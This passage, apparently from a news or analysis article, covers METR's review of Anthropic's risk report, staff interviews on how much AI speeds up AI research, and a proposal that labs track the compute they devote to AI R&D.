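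In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could fully replace researchers. The interviews in the later study fit this criticism. Staff told METR that research was speeding up mainly because AI helped people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

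McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

To settle the dispute over credit, such an analysis would have to include figures for experiment compute before and after October 2025, separate from compute for final training runs and agents. Anthropic has proposed that labs track how much compute they devote to AI R&D, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A single total would help less, because it would rise whether a lab ran more experiments, trained a larger model or gave its researchers more agents.
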